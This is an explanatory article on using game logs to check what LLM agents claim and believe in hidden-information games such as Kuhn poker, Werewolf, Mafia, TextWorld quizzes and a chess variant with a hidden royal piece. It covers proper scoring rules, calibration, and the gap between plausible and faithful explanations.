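# Using environment state to check what LLM agents say and believe under hidden information

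## Games with hidden information and the record they keep

A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. An LLM agent is an LLM whose replies count as actions, such as a purchase, a vote or a bet. Researchers often study these agents in games with hidden information, such as poker or the party game Werewolf, where players must act without seeing some of the facts that decide the result and work out what they can from how others behave. The software that runs the game records these hidden facts, such as which cards were dealt, so a researcher can ask an agent what it thinks they are and compare its answer with the record. A researcher can also compute what a careful player with the same information could have concluded, and compare the agent's beliefs, reasons and moves with that.

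### How a language model plays a game

The engine is the program that runs the game. It holds the environment state, which is everything in the game at a given moment, whether or not the players can see it. The model receives a text description of its situation and responds in text, so some software has to connect it to the engine.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, describe this setup for a nine-player game of Werewolf. Three players are werewolves, who know one another and choose a victim each night. The other six try to identify them through discussion and vote them out by day; one of the six, the seer, may privately check one player per night. Only the game engine stores everyone's role. Before each decision, a component called the context builder assembles a view for the player whose turn it is from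 the public history (speeches, votes and deaths), the private events that player witnessed, the list of living players, and the legal actions. The seer's view therefore includes the results of the seer's checks, a werewolf's view includes the names of the other werewolves, and an ordinary villager's view includes neither.

Gao and colleagues enforce this separation in code rather than through a prompt instruction. The context builder converts each view to plain data, with no link back to the engine's objects, before the model receives it. All later comparisons depend on this, because if the view leaked the true roles, the model would not have to infer them.

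The model's reply goes through three steps before it reaches the game engine. A parser extracts the intended action, a filter removes or rejects text that doesn't belong in the game (such as a player's private reasoning or a remark about being an AI), and a validator confirms that the rules allow the move. If any step fails, the system substitutes a safe legal action where it can and records the substitution. The engine then applies the action, updates the state and logs the event, and the loop repeats for the next player.

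For every decision, the system also stores a trace with the player's role, the phase of the game, a summary of the input, the action, the number of retries and any substitution. Evaluators need this record to avoid crediting the model with votes that the fallback rule cast. The true roles are used only after the game has ended, for questions such as whether a vote targeted a werewolf.

### The basic terms, in three-card poker

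The remaining terms are easier to grasp in a very small game. Around 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a model of poker simple enough to analyze completely. Kuhn poker uses three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the chip. If the first player checks, the second can also check or can bet one chip, in which case the first must fold or call. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card takes the pot.

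The environment state of a hand consists of both players' cards, the card on the table and the bets so far. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely available library of games for research, represents this state as a history, the sequence of all actions since the start. The deal counts as the action of a special player called chance. The history is the true state of the world, and some of its actions may be private. On its turn, a player receives an observation, a partial view of the state that here contains the player's own card and the public bets. The hidden state is the part of the environment state that the agent cannot observe when it acts. In Kuhn poker, this is effectively the opponent's card, because the two players' cards together determine the card on the table.

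Histories that look the same to a player form an information set. Suppose the first player holds the Queen, has checked and now faces a bet. The opponent may hold the King or the Jack. The two possible histories look the same to the first player, so they belong to one information set. The game has six possible deals, and each leads to four points at which a player may have to act, for a total of 24. Each of these points looks the same as exactly one other to the player who must act, so the game has 12 information sets.

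A policy is a way of playing that gives a probability for every legal action in each information set. "Call if the opponent has the Jack, fold if the opponent has the King" is good advice, but it is not a policy for the player with the Queen, because the two cases lie in the same information set and the player must use the same probabilities in both. This matters when judging an agent afterwards, because the log shows which card the opponent had.

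A stated belief consists of the probabilities or claims about the hidden state that an agent gives when asked or writes in its reasoning. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) collect it through a separate call after the model chooses each action. The call presents the same state and asks for probabilities over the hidden state, without showing the chosen action. The log has one row per decision, containing the prompt, the legal actions, the action taken, the reward and the stated belief. This belief is the model's answer to a separate question, and Kingston and colleagues do not claim that the model acted on it.

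### What can be hidden

Some hidden facts, such as cards and roles, stay fixed during play. Others change by chance or through another player's secret moves. In a simulated supply chain, a supplier may fail at random on any day, and the agent that places the orders may learn of it only when a delivery does not arrive. In Dark Hex, a version of the board game Hex, neither player sees where the other has placed stones, so the hidden part of the board grows with the opponent's moves.

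Simultaneous choices also count as facts that a player controls. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. The game is unchanged if one player writes down its choice and lays the paper face down before the other chooses. The second player then faces three possible histories, one for each choice the first player may have written.

Kingston and colleagues use five games, which cover two of these possibilities. None has a hidden fact that changes by chance once play begins.

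| Game | What the player cannot see | Where it comes from | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | the opponent's card | the deal | 12 |
| Leduc poker (two betting rounds and a shared public card) | the rank of the opponent's card | the deal | 936 |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | the opponent's die | a roll at the start | 24,576 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | the opponent's current bid | the opponent's choice | 162 |
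| Dark Hex, 2×2 board | the opponent's stones | the opponent's moves | 134 |

An evaluator can check a claim about a fixed card or role against the final record. To check a claim about a supplier, the evaluator needs the state at the time the agent made the claim, because "the supplier is working" may be true on Monday and false on Wednesday. If the log keeps only the last state, the evaluator would mark an accurate report as wrong. The agent should also become less confident that a supplier is working if it hears no news, since the supplier could fail on any day, but a lack of news is no reason to become less sure about a card.

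When another player controls the hidden fact, its probabilities also can't be calculated from the cards in a deck. Before anyone has bet in Kuhn poker, a player with the Queen can say that the opponent is equally likely to hold the King or the Jack. In Dark Hex, a player can't say how likely the opponent's first stone is to be in any given place without assuming something about how the opponent plays.

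### Why evaluators want the log

Counting a player's winnings is a slow and imprecise way to assess how well it plays. When both sides play Kuhn poker optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. But every hand ends in a gain or loss of at least one chip, so luck obscures this average, and it takes at least about 1,300 hands for a loss of that size to be two standard errors from zero. Kingston and colleagues note that poor decisions still win some hands. The problem is worse in Werewolf, where a player can vote well and still lose because of teammates' mistakes.

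A clear change in win rate may not show how the agents' play changed. Gao and colleagues compared 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds. In only one game of each pair, the agents received computed estimates of who was likely to be a werewolf. The villagers' side won 39% of the games with the estimates and 20.5% of those without. Yet the agents' actions matched the top suspect only about 21% of the time, and the villagers' side benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the villagers' side did. Gao and colleagues leave open what changed in the agents' play.

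Research on language models in games moved only gradually from evaluating results to evaluating single decisions. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) already had models reason about hidden states. In one of its games, a player called Bob sees which of two states the world is in and acts. The other player, Gopher, sees only Bob's action and must respond. The prompt contained worked examples showing how to infer the likely state from what Bob's action would have been worth to him in each one. But this belief was an intermediate step, and the score was how often the model picked the best response.

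Kingston and colleagues summarize the work that followed. GTBench (2024) ranked models mainly by outcomes. Suspicion-Agent (2024), built on GPT-4, wrote out its beliefs in free text, but its developers scored it by the chips it won and did not check those beliefs against a computed probability. PokerBench (2025) compared each decision with a poker solver's answer. Kingston and colleagues' own study scores both the stated belief and the action at every decision.

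Scoring decisions one by one requires something to score them against. Human readers could do the scoring, but the runs that Kingston and colleagues carried out without memory between hands contain 1,191,747 decisions by language models. At one minute each, scoring them would take close to 20,000 hours, and the readers would still have to consult the log to find out what the opponent held.

A cheaper option is to use a second language model as a judge, which reads the agent's explanation and decides whether it holds up. The judge may, however, be swayed by how the explanation reads. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question about it and a candidate answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

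Without an explanation, the judges rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. This fell to 29.7% with an ordinary justification and 28.6% with a step-by-step chain of reasoning. Empty text formatted like an explanation did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to content that supported the answer. With explanations, they also accepted more of the correct answers. Cai and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in their average ability to tell right from wrong.

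Two of the proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was present, although Luna showed the same weakness as the other judges on a separate set of questions. These questions were about pictures, so the percentages do not apply to games, though the mechanism might. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports a related result for written questions. When the experimenters inserted factual statements that broke up a fluent chain of reasoning, almost all the judges became less willing to accept the answer. An agent playing a hidden-information game writes this kind of fluent, relevant prose about its moves.

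The log does not have that weakness, because it contains the opponent's card regardless of what the agent has written about it. Looking up the card takes almost no compute, even a million times.

### A hand of Kuhn poker

One hand will serve as an example throughout. The agent moves first, holds the Queen and checks. The opponent bets one chip, which brings the pot to three. The agent can fold and lose its ante, or call and finish the hand two chips up or down. When asked what the opponent holds, the agent says the King is 70% likely, which leaves 30% for the Jack. The log shows that the opponent holds the Jack.

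The agent gave the King a probability of 70% when the opponent held the Jack, so any score against the logged card, such as the Brier score, will penalize it. But the agent did not claim that the card was the King, and a 70% estimate implies that the card will be the Jack three times in ten. Looking more carefully would not have helped, because a player in that seat sees the same thing whichever card the opponent holds. Whether 70% was too high, too low or about right depends on how often this opponent bets with a King and how often with a Jack, which the log of a single hand does not show. The log would record whether the agent then called or folded, but not whether the 70% estimate influenced that choice.

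## Which claims the record can check

Suppose the agent in that hand folds its Queen and writes: "The pot is three chips and he holds the King. He rarely bluffs, so I folded because of the odds." This explanation contains four kinds of claim, and the log is a much better check on some than on others.

### Four kinds of claim

"The pot is three chips" is a claim about a fact the agent could observe. The log lists every bet, so a program can add them up. It also includes the text the agent received, which shows whether the agent had been given the information. That is nearly everything an evaluator needs to check the claim. In games with a map to explore, what an agent could observe depends on where it has been, so the evaluator also needs a record of its movements.

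An agent that says "He holds the King" about its opponent is making a claim about a hidden fact. The log shows whether the claim is true, but not whether the agent had good grounds for it, which depends on how the opponent bets.

An evaluator can use the log to check a claim about another player's habits, such as "He rarely bluffs". In Kuhn poker, betting with the Jack is a bluff, so the evaluator can count how often the opponent bet when he held it, including hands in which he never showed the card. This takes many hands, and someone must decide what counts as "rarely". Claims about intentions, such as that the opponent "wants me to think he has the King", are harder to check because the log records his bet but not why he made it.

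In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested claims about habits by seating six LLMs at Texas Hold'em tables with five rule-based players. Each rule-based player kept to a fixed style, such as calling often but seldom raising, so the researchers knew its habits in advance. After each hand, the LLMs updated numerical ratings of their opponents on five traits. The researchers then ranked the players by these ratings and by statistics from the log, and compared the two rankings.

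Ratings of aggressiveness generally matched how often the players raised or folded. For bluffing, the best match varied by model. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings best fit the rate of attempted bluffs, Llama 4 Maverick's fit the rate of raises, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fit the rate of successful bluffs, but inversely. Wang and colleagues report only the best-matching statistic for each model, and a close match across just five players can easily arise by chance. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models' bluffing ratings measured the same thing.

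When an agent says "I folded because of the odds", part of the claim is checkable. Calling costs one chip and can win three, so calling is profitable on average if the agent wins more than one time in four. An evaluator who knows how the opponent bets can work out whether the odds favored folding. But the environment state can't show whether the odds led the model to fold, because the engine receives only the model's finished reply.

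### Truth, support and faithfulness

An evaluator can ask whether a claim is true, whether it is supported, and, if it gives a reason, whether that reason is faithful. A claim is true if it matches the environment state at the time it refers to. It is supported if what the agent had seen by then gave good grounds for it. A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. Some invented hands of Kuhn poker show how a claim can have some of these properties and lack others.

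In one hand, the agent holds the Queen and is about to make the first move. It says the opponent has the Jack, which is correct. But nobody has bet yet, so the opponent is just as likely to have the King, and the agent has no evidence for its claim.

In another hand, the agent has learned from hundreds of games against this opponent that he bets with every King but with only one Jack in ten. The agent holds the Queen, checks and faces a bet. Ten out of eleven such bets come from a King, so the agent says that he has the King. This time he has the Jack, so the claim is false, even though the agent drew the right conclusion from what it knew.

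Finally, suppose an agent holding the Jack folds to a bet and explains that the Jack cannot beat any other card. This is true, and the agent has all the evidence it needs, because the Jack is the lowest card. But this agent folds to every bet and would have folded the King as well, so its stated reason did not affect the move. The log of this hand would look the same if the agent had folded because of its card. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would need a further test, such as replaying the hand with a different card.

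That explanation would also convince most readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct.

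Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment. People cannot see how the model reached its answer, so their ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility. They also rule out answer keys written by people, because these show what the model should have done. A good method must be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Checking an agent's statements against a game log is a better test of truth than using a human or LLM judge, because persuasive prose can't affect the log. But it doesn't test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition from Camburu that makes the same distinction, treating a correct argument for solving the task as independent of how the model made its decision.

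An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could use the highlights to judge when to trust the model, but the highlights would contain no information about the model's reasoning. Similarly, an agent's explanations could sound better whenever its moves were better, even if they didn't describe how it chose those moves.

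Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be completely faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is, which may differ between tasks or kinds of input. An agent's stated reasons might be fairly faithful for simple folds and much less so for bluffs.

Wang and colleagues use "faithful" more loosely, for any explanation that is consistent with the action and with quantities such as the odds. They acknowledge that their rule-based check does not establish whether an explanation is correct. The check can catch a reason that contradicts the game, but the agent that folds every hand would pass whenever folding happened to be right.

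### From the record to a verdict

When an evaluator finds a mismatch between a claim and the log and concludes that the agent made a mistake, the argument has four premises:

1. Completeness: the log contains the relevant fact as it stood at the time in question.
2. Translation: the claim corresponds to a state predicate, meaning a function that takes the environment state and returns true or false.
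3. Access: the agent could have known the answer from what it had observed.
4. Sincerity: the agent meant what it said.

Completeness and translation are enough to show that the claim is false. Concluding that the agent should have known better also requires access, and concluding that the agent believed the claim requires sincerity.

A claim about the pot normally meets all four conditions. A claim about the agent's own reasons fails the completeness condition, because the engine doesn't record how the model reached its decision. A claim about another player's intentions also fails it, unless that player is a program whose rules the evaluator can read.

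Claims about habits more often fail at the translation step. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) carried out this step in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, using a version of Battleship. One player cannot see the ships and asks yes-or-no questions, and a partner who sees the whole board answers them. A question such as "Is there a ship in the top row?" becomes a short Python function, and running it on the true board gives the answer. The claim "there is a ship in the top row" would translate in the same way.

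Grand and colleagues gave 15 language models questions that people had asked while playing. When the models reasoned step by step and wrote code, their accuracy was 14.7 percentage points higher on average than when they answered directly. The models did much worse on questions that depended on context than on questions that didn't, while people did about equally well on both. "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" depends on which ship the players were discussing, and "Is there a ship near the center?" depends on what counts as near. Grand and colleagues removed questions whose answers their annotators disagreed about, leaving 931. An evaluator who filtered an agent's explanations this way would lose many claims like "he rarely bluffs".

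An agent can't see hidden facts, so a false claim such as "he holds the King" is not necessarily a mistake. The evaluator can instead determine what the agent could have worked out. This is easiest in a game like Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. For example, when a hint points out all of a player's 1s, that player can work out that their other cards are not 1s.

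*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) uses a program to compute, from the rules and history of the game, which colors and ranks each card could still have, and compares the results with the model's own deductions. If a model still lists 1 as a possible rank for a card after a hint has ruled it out, the model has missed something it could have known, whatever the card turns out to be.

Any kind of claim may be insincere when players benefit from deceiving one another, as when a werewolf claims to be a villager. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) avoids most of this problem by using a game in which all players share one score, so they have no reason to mislead their partners.

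### Checking what agents know about a text world

An agent has no access to a fact it never went to look for, even one in plain view somewhere in the game. Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering*, tested this with agents trained by trial and error, before LLM agents existed. The agents explored a small house described in text and answered a question such as "Is ghargh edible?" The name was made up, so an agent could not rely on general knowledge and had to find the ghargh and try to eat it. The software had the correct answer and also checked whether the agent had gathered enough evidence for it.

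When trained on only a few games, the agents reached 100% accuracy on these questions in training while gathering almost none of the evidence. They had memorized the answers, so their answers were true but unsupported, and in new games they did no better than chance. On questions about where an object was, agents trained on a constant supply of new games answered correctly in at most 28% of the test games. But they were always right if the object was in view when they stopped exploring, so the difficulty was finding it.

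*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to LLM agents. Its method, Task2Quiz, gives an agent tasks in a text game and then quizzes it about the game world. The games run on TextWorld, which Yuan and colleagues also used. TextWorld stores the world as a list of facts, such as which room an apple is in, which doors are locked and which key fits which lock. A program turns each fact into one or more questions, such as "Where is the apple?" and "Is the apple in the kitchen?" The correct answers come from the same list, so no human or LLM has to grade the agent's answers.

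The quiz covers object locations, connections between rooms, directions, matching keys and locks, and properties such as whether a box is locked. Its questions are about the world at the start of the game, so the answers don't change when the agent unlocks a door.

The benchmark contains 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions, though the averages that Liu and colleagues give for each difficulty level imply slightly fewer tasks (about 204) and questions (about 1,949). Ten environments are easy, with 3–5 rooms; ten are medium, with 6–10; and ten are hard, with 16–20. To give the agent a chance to see the whole world, a program creates a candidate task for each reachable room and object. It then repeatedly selects the task that covers the most of what remains, until the selected tasks together cover everything.

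Because an agent may fail a task or miss part of the world, Task2Quiz gives each question one or more prerequisites, the minimum the agent must have done to be expected to know the answer. If the question is where the apple is, and the apple is in the kitchen, the agent must have reached the kitchen. If it has not, the correct answer changes to "non-answerable", and an agent that guesses "the kitchen" gets no credit. The scoring therefore considers whether the agent had evidence for its answer as well as whether the answer is true. It checks for evidence only roughly, because the prerequisites show what the agent had the opportunity to learn and may miss what it could have inferred by other means.

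The table shows the results for agents without a separate memory system, in percent.

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz, overall | Location | Connections | Directions | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 | 35.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 | 27.58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 | 35.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 | 43.65 |

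GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks and had the lowest quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed the fewest and had the highest. Adding the A-MEM memory system to Qwen3-32B raised its quiz score to 60.29%, the best of any combination, but cut its task success to 18.30%. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy environments and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score stayed about the same.

Liu and colleagues conclude that completing tasks is different from knowing the world. An agent can complete a task by following one route without learning what lies elsewhere. It can also know where everything is and still fail because it plans badly, and longer tasks give it more chances to do so.

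The quiz scores need caution, however, because "non-answerable" earns as much credit as a correct fact. An agent that never left the first room and gave this answer to every question would score close to 100%. Liu and colleagues found that agents often earned credit this way on questions about connections and directions, which are also the questions where Qwen3-32B leads GPT-5.1 by the most. Qwen3-32B's high score may partly reflect how little of the world it saw. The same effect could help explain why GLM-4.6's score held steady in hard environments.

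Location questions are a better test, because the agents had usually met the prerequisites for them. On these questions, the four models scored within six points of one another, even though GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B. This supports the view that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows, but it does not show that weaker agents know more. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* similarly argues for testing agents with varied questions about the whole environment, because task scores do not show whether agents could answer them.

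Agents did poorly on questions about properties, which often require an extra action to answer, such as trying to open a box to see whether it is locked. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since developers generally optimize agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible. Results from *Look Before You Leap* (2026) fit this explanation. The experimenters gave agents up to 100 steps to explore three environments without a task and counted how many of the important places, objects and states they found. One small model, Qwen3-4B, found 28.5% of them on average, but only 18.8% after further training to complete tasks.

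## Scoring beliefs against the actual hidden state

The questions in Task2Quiz have definite answers that an agent can find by exploring. A poker player can't find out the opponent's card before acting, so it can at best give a probability. An evaluator can still score those probabilities against the log if there are enough cases.

### From a question to a score

At a chosen point in the game, the software prompts the agent for probabilities over the possible hidden states, in a machine-readable format. It stores the answer where the other players cannot see it and, in the strictest version, where the agent won't see it on later turns either. Otherwise the question could change the game, since an agent that has written "70% King" might play differently from one that was never asked. After the game, the evaluator compares the answer with the actual hidden state at the time of the question.

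The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false), averaged over all cases. Lower scores are better. In the hand of Kuhn poker described earlier, the agent gave the King 70% and the card was the Jack, so the agent scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A 50–50 answer would have scored 0.25, and certainty in the King would have scored 1. Some researchers add up the squared differences for every possible state, which doubles these figures, so Brier scores from different studies are not always comparable.

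The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the opponent holds the King in a share *q* of such hands, and the agent always gives the King a probability of *p*. The agent's average score is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the agent's answer. The term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so an agent that thinks the King is 70% likely gets its best expected score by answering 70%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

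The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because an agent can score better by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the King turns up 70% of the time and lower scores are better. An honest agent that states 70% averages 0.42, while an agent that claims certainty averages 0.30. Under the Brier score, the honest agent averages 0.21 and the certain one 0.30. An evaluator who used the absolute difference would rank the wrong agent first even if the agents didn't know how they would be scored and so had no reason to exaggerate. *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a study in which language models watch a game instead of playing it, also uses proper scoring rules to assess stated uncertainty.

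One deal is too few to judge an agent's beliefs. An agent that correctly puts the probability at 70% will still score 0.49 in three hands out of ten, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get for answering 50–50. Over many hands its average score is better, but only by 0.04 per hand, and it takes about 84 hands for that lead to reach two standard errors. Comparing the answer with the posterior instead of the dealt card removes this luck, but it requires a model of how the opponent bets.

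The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, and an agent can do well on one but badly on the other. Accuracy is how often the agent's top guess is right. Calibration is whether things the agent calls 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time. A player with the Queen who answers 50–50 before anyone has bet is perfectly calibrated but guesses no better than chance. Another player might name the right card in 70% of hands but always claim to be 95% sure. This player is more accurate, yet averages a Brier score of about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50–50. To find out whether a poor score comes from low accuracy or poor calibration, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and check how many in each group were right.

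### Regent Chess

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, applied this method to a chess variant he designed. In Regent Chess, a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, the piece that currently holds royal status. The king starts as the Regent. From the fourth turn on, a player may secretly transfer royal status to any of their other pieces, and may do so again 15 moves later. This transfer, called a Crown Shift, does not use up the turn. The software logs every shift, so an evaluator can determine which piece was the Regent at any point.

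Players get some evidence about which piece is the opponent's Regent. The software announces check whenever the original king is under attack, even if another piece is now the Regent. A player whose king is still royal has to respond, so a player who ignores the check reveals that the Regent is some other piece.

On each turn, the model received the board, its own past moves, its color and the location of its own Regent. In a single reply, it returned a move and a list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be, with a probability for each. It could assign the remaining probability to "some other piece". The opponent was a simple program with fixed rules that did not try to model the LLM's beliefs. Every model faced the same program, so Joshi could compare them without worrying that some had met stronger opposition.

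His baseline was a uniform guess, which gives each of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability, or about 8% each with 12 pieces left. He scored beliefs in two ways. The first compared the probability the model had given each captured piece with whether that piece was the Regent. The second used every square the model listed on every turn. Both left out the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is still the Regent.

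Joshi ran the full analysis on one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the first batch of games, the model captured 22 pieces that it had given a probability of 0.5 or more of being the Regent, and none of them was. In a second batch, run to check the result, one of 40 such pieces was the Regent. A calibrated model would have been right at least half the time. The model's Brier score for captures was 0.1445, about seven times the uniform guess's 0.0203, and the second batch gave almost the same ratio.

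Both scores are well below the 0.25 that a coin-flip guess scores in Kuhn poker because a captured piece is rarely the Regent. When the piece is ordinary, the penalty is less than 0.01 for a uniform guess of 8% and 0.81 for a claim of 90%. Captures made at high confidence account for 99.3% of the gap between the model and the baseline in the first batch and 98.7% in the second.

ConfidenceBench, a 2026 benchmark of how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy in general, had already ranked Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of 15 models, so the chess result might only reflect a known weakness. Joshi argues that it doesn't, because Flash-Lite did badly only in a narrow band of captures and a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere. This argument is weak because the squared penalty concentrates any overconfident model's losses in its most confident answers, while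 answers close to the uniform guess always score about the same as the uniform guess.

His other results suggest a broader problem. When he scored every turn after the opening, Flash-Lite's beliefs were again worse than the uniform guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. The gap grew to about 0.1 when he scored only later turns.

For four other configurations, he counted only how often confident captures were right.

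| Model | Token limit per reply | Confident captures that were right | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,096 | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16,384 | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,096 | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

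In the first three rows, the whole interval lies below 50%, the minimum for a calibrated model. The last two rows include too few captures to distinguish good calibration from very poor calibration. Joshi treats only the difference between the first and last rows as statistically clear. That seems too cautious, since the interval for Flash-Lite also lies entirely below both intervals for Gemini 3 Flash.

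Joshi warns against reading the table as evidence that stronger models are better calibrated. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a higher token limit raised its rate by 10.8 points, not much less than the 14.9-point gap between it and GPT-5 mini. The samples are so small that this rise could be chance. GPT-5 mini also ran at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because its provider allows no other value.

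Captured pieces are also a biased sample. A player captures a piece partly because the opponent has left it exposed, and exposed pieces are less likely than others to be the Regent. A correct capture also ends the game, so one game can contribute several misses but at most one hit. These facts help explain the low hit rate, but they don't justify the model's confidence. The model could see that a piece was exposed, and a player that used all its evidence would have lowered its estimate that the piece was the Regent.

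### Whether anyone could have done better

If a task is impossible, failing at it is weak evidence about a model. Joshi could investigate whether the task was possible because the opponent in his experiment was a program whose code he could read. He compared a predictor that used only what the players could see with an oracle predictor that also had access to the game's internal state.

To find the Regent, a predictor must work out whether a Crown Shift has happened and, if so, which piece received the royal status. The second part was fairly easy. Given that a shift had occurred, features of the visible position put the right piece among the top three guesses 83.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a naive guess. But this opponent timed its shifts almost at random, and even the oracle could hardly forecast them better than the public predictor, so good guesses about the piece were of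 little use. After the opening, none of the predictors Joshi tried, including a hand-built tracker with full access to the internal state, reliably beat the uniform guess.

So the fault in Flash-Lite's predictions was overconfidence about where the Regent was, rather than failure to find it. Spreading its probability evenly over the pieces would have scored far better. Joshi likewise argues that confidence should be low when the hidden state is hard to identify. He does not prove that no better predictor exists, and an opponent that timed its shifts in response to the position might be easier to predict.

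The game results would not have revealed any of this. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the Regent was on one square, 20% that it was on another, and nothing to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the Regent.

### Asking after every remark in Mafia

Unlike Regent Chess, Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, involves conversation. Players' beliefs can change each time someone speaks, so asking about them only once per turn would miss many of the changes. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, 2026) describes software that questions every living player after every public remark. The software pauses the game, copies each player's message history, adds the questions to the copy, records the answers and deletes the copy. The game then continues from the original history, which does not include the questions.

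To check that the questions did not affect play, Karpov ran 240 games, some with questions and some without. The Mafia won 70.0% of the games in one group and 74.2% in the other, a difference well within chance. A comparison of this size could easily miss a real difference of ten points, so the better reason to think the questions had no effect is that the players' prompts never include them. The method takes a lot of computation, because a typical game needs 27 calls to the model for the moves and another 631 for the questions.

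The agents stated which role they thought each player had and how confident they were, from 0 to 100, or answered "Unknown". The main results come from 32 seven-player games played by DeepSeek's chat model.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 360 | 46.4% |
| 40–59 | 2,320 | 43.0% |
| 60–79 | 3,338 | 46.0% |
| 80–99 | 994 | 54.6% |

The agents' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right. Answers given at 20–39 were right about as often as answers given at 60–79, and the most confident answers were right only slightly more than half the time. Karpov reports an expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, of 0.168. It was 0.222 in another batch of DeepSeek games with differently worded questions, and 0.285 in 100 games played by GPT-4o mini. The Mafia agents were overconfident at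 the top of the scale, as with the captures in Regent Chess, but they were also underconfident at the bottom.

Karpov also asked the agents which players suspected them. The engine doesn't record who suspects whom, so he compared these predictions with what the other players said about the agent when questioned at the same moment. Agents predicted suspicion 1.53 times as often as the others reported it, and the gap was larger for innocent players than for the Mafia. This compares two self-reports, as Karpov notes, so it is weaker evidence than a check against the assigned roles.

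### Choices that change the score

Both studies contain comparisons in which the same agents look better or worse depending on how the researcher asked or counted.

Whether agents are asked about their beliefs before or after they act can change what their answers measure. In Karpov's games, innocent players voted for the top suspect in their last pre-vote ranking 64.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% by chance. The match rose to 95.1% when he used the ranking they gave just after the vote. Karpov concludes that the later answer repeats the action the agent has just taken. Kingston and colleagues reduce this problem by hiding the chosen action from the agent.

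Joshi asked for the belief and the move in one reply, so both come from the same call to the model, but writing one may influence the other. A separate call on a copy does not affect the move, but it may not capture the belief the model held when it moved. Separate calls are also noisy. Joshi, citing MafiaScope, reports that repeating a question from the same frozen state changes the answer 34.8% of the time. If so, a single answer is a rough sample of what the model might have said.

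Testing a model on isolated positions is cheaper than running whole games, but it can be misleading about how the model will perform in them. When Joshi tested Flash-Lite on isolated positions, 89.3% of its replies contained both a valid move and a valid set of probabilities, compared with 60.9% in real games. For a second configuration, the share fell from 53.6% to 12.4%. These figures measure the format of the replies, not whether the beliefs were right, but format matters because an evaluator can't score a reply that a program can't read.

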